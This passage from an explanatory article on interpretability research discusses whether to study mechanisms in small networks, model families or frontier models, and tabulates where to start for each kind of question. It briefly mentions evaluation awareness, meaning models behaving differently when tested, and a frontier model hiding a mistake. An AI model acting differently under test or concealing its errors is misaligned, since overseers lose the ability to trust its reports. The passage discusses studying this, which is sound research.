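Many researchers already combine the two approaches. The simplest way is to work out a mechanism in a small network and then look for it in a large one, as researchers did with induction heads and the circular representation of numbers. Researchers have also worked in the other direction, training an open model to show evaluation awareness after it appeared in frontier models, so that outsiders could study it too. Gao suggests connecting the two approaches more closely by training a sparse, readable network to match an existing model on one narrow kind of input.

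A family of models in several sizes can show whether a mechanism becomes more or less important with scale. Yin and Steinhardt needed one to discover that induction heads matter less for learning from examples in larger models. But extending such a trend to frontier models is risky. The original Pythia models span a 170-fold range of sizes, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model has about 130 times as many weights as the biggest of them, so a trend found in Pythia would have to continue over almost as wide a range again.

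Companies can skip that step by studying their own models. Lindsey's team of five explores new Claude models before outsiders can use them and can draw on private training records. Nanda and colleagues think this helps explain why the team succeeds with loosely planned projects, since almost anything it looks at is new. They don't expect most researchers to be in that position.

The best starting point therefore depends on the question:

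| Question | Where to start | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How can a network carry out a simple computation? | a toy or small network | larger models may do it differently |
| Does a new method find the right circuit? | a small network with a known circuit | the method may fail on large models |
| Does a mechanism matter more as models grow? | a family of sizes | the trend may not continue |
| Why does this model behave differently when tested? | the model itself | the next model may differ |
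| Can outsiders find a fault in a closed model? | its analog, if one exists | the fault may appear only at full size |

Nanda and colleagues add that the further a model is from future systems, the more a study's value lies in its methods. A team that explains how GPT-2 small copies names has learned little that a company could use directly. If researchers later use the same method to explain why a frontier model hid a mistake, the practice on GPT-2 small will have been worthwhile even if the two models share no circuits.
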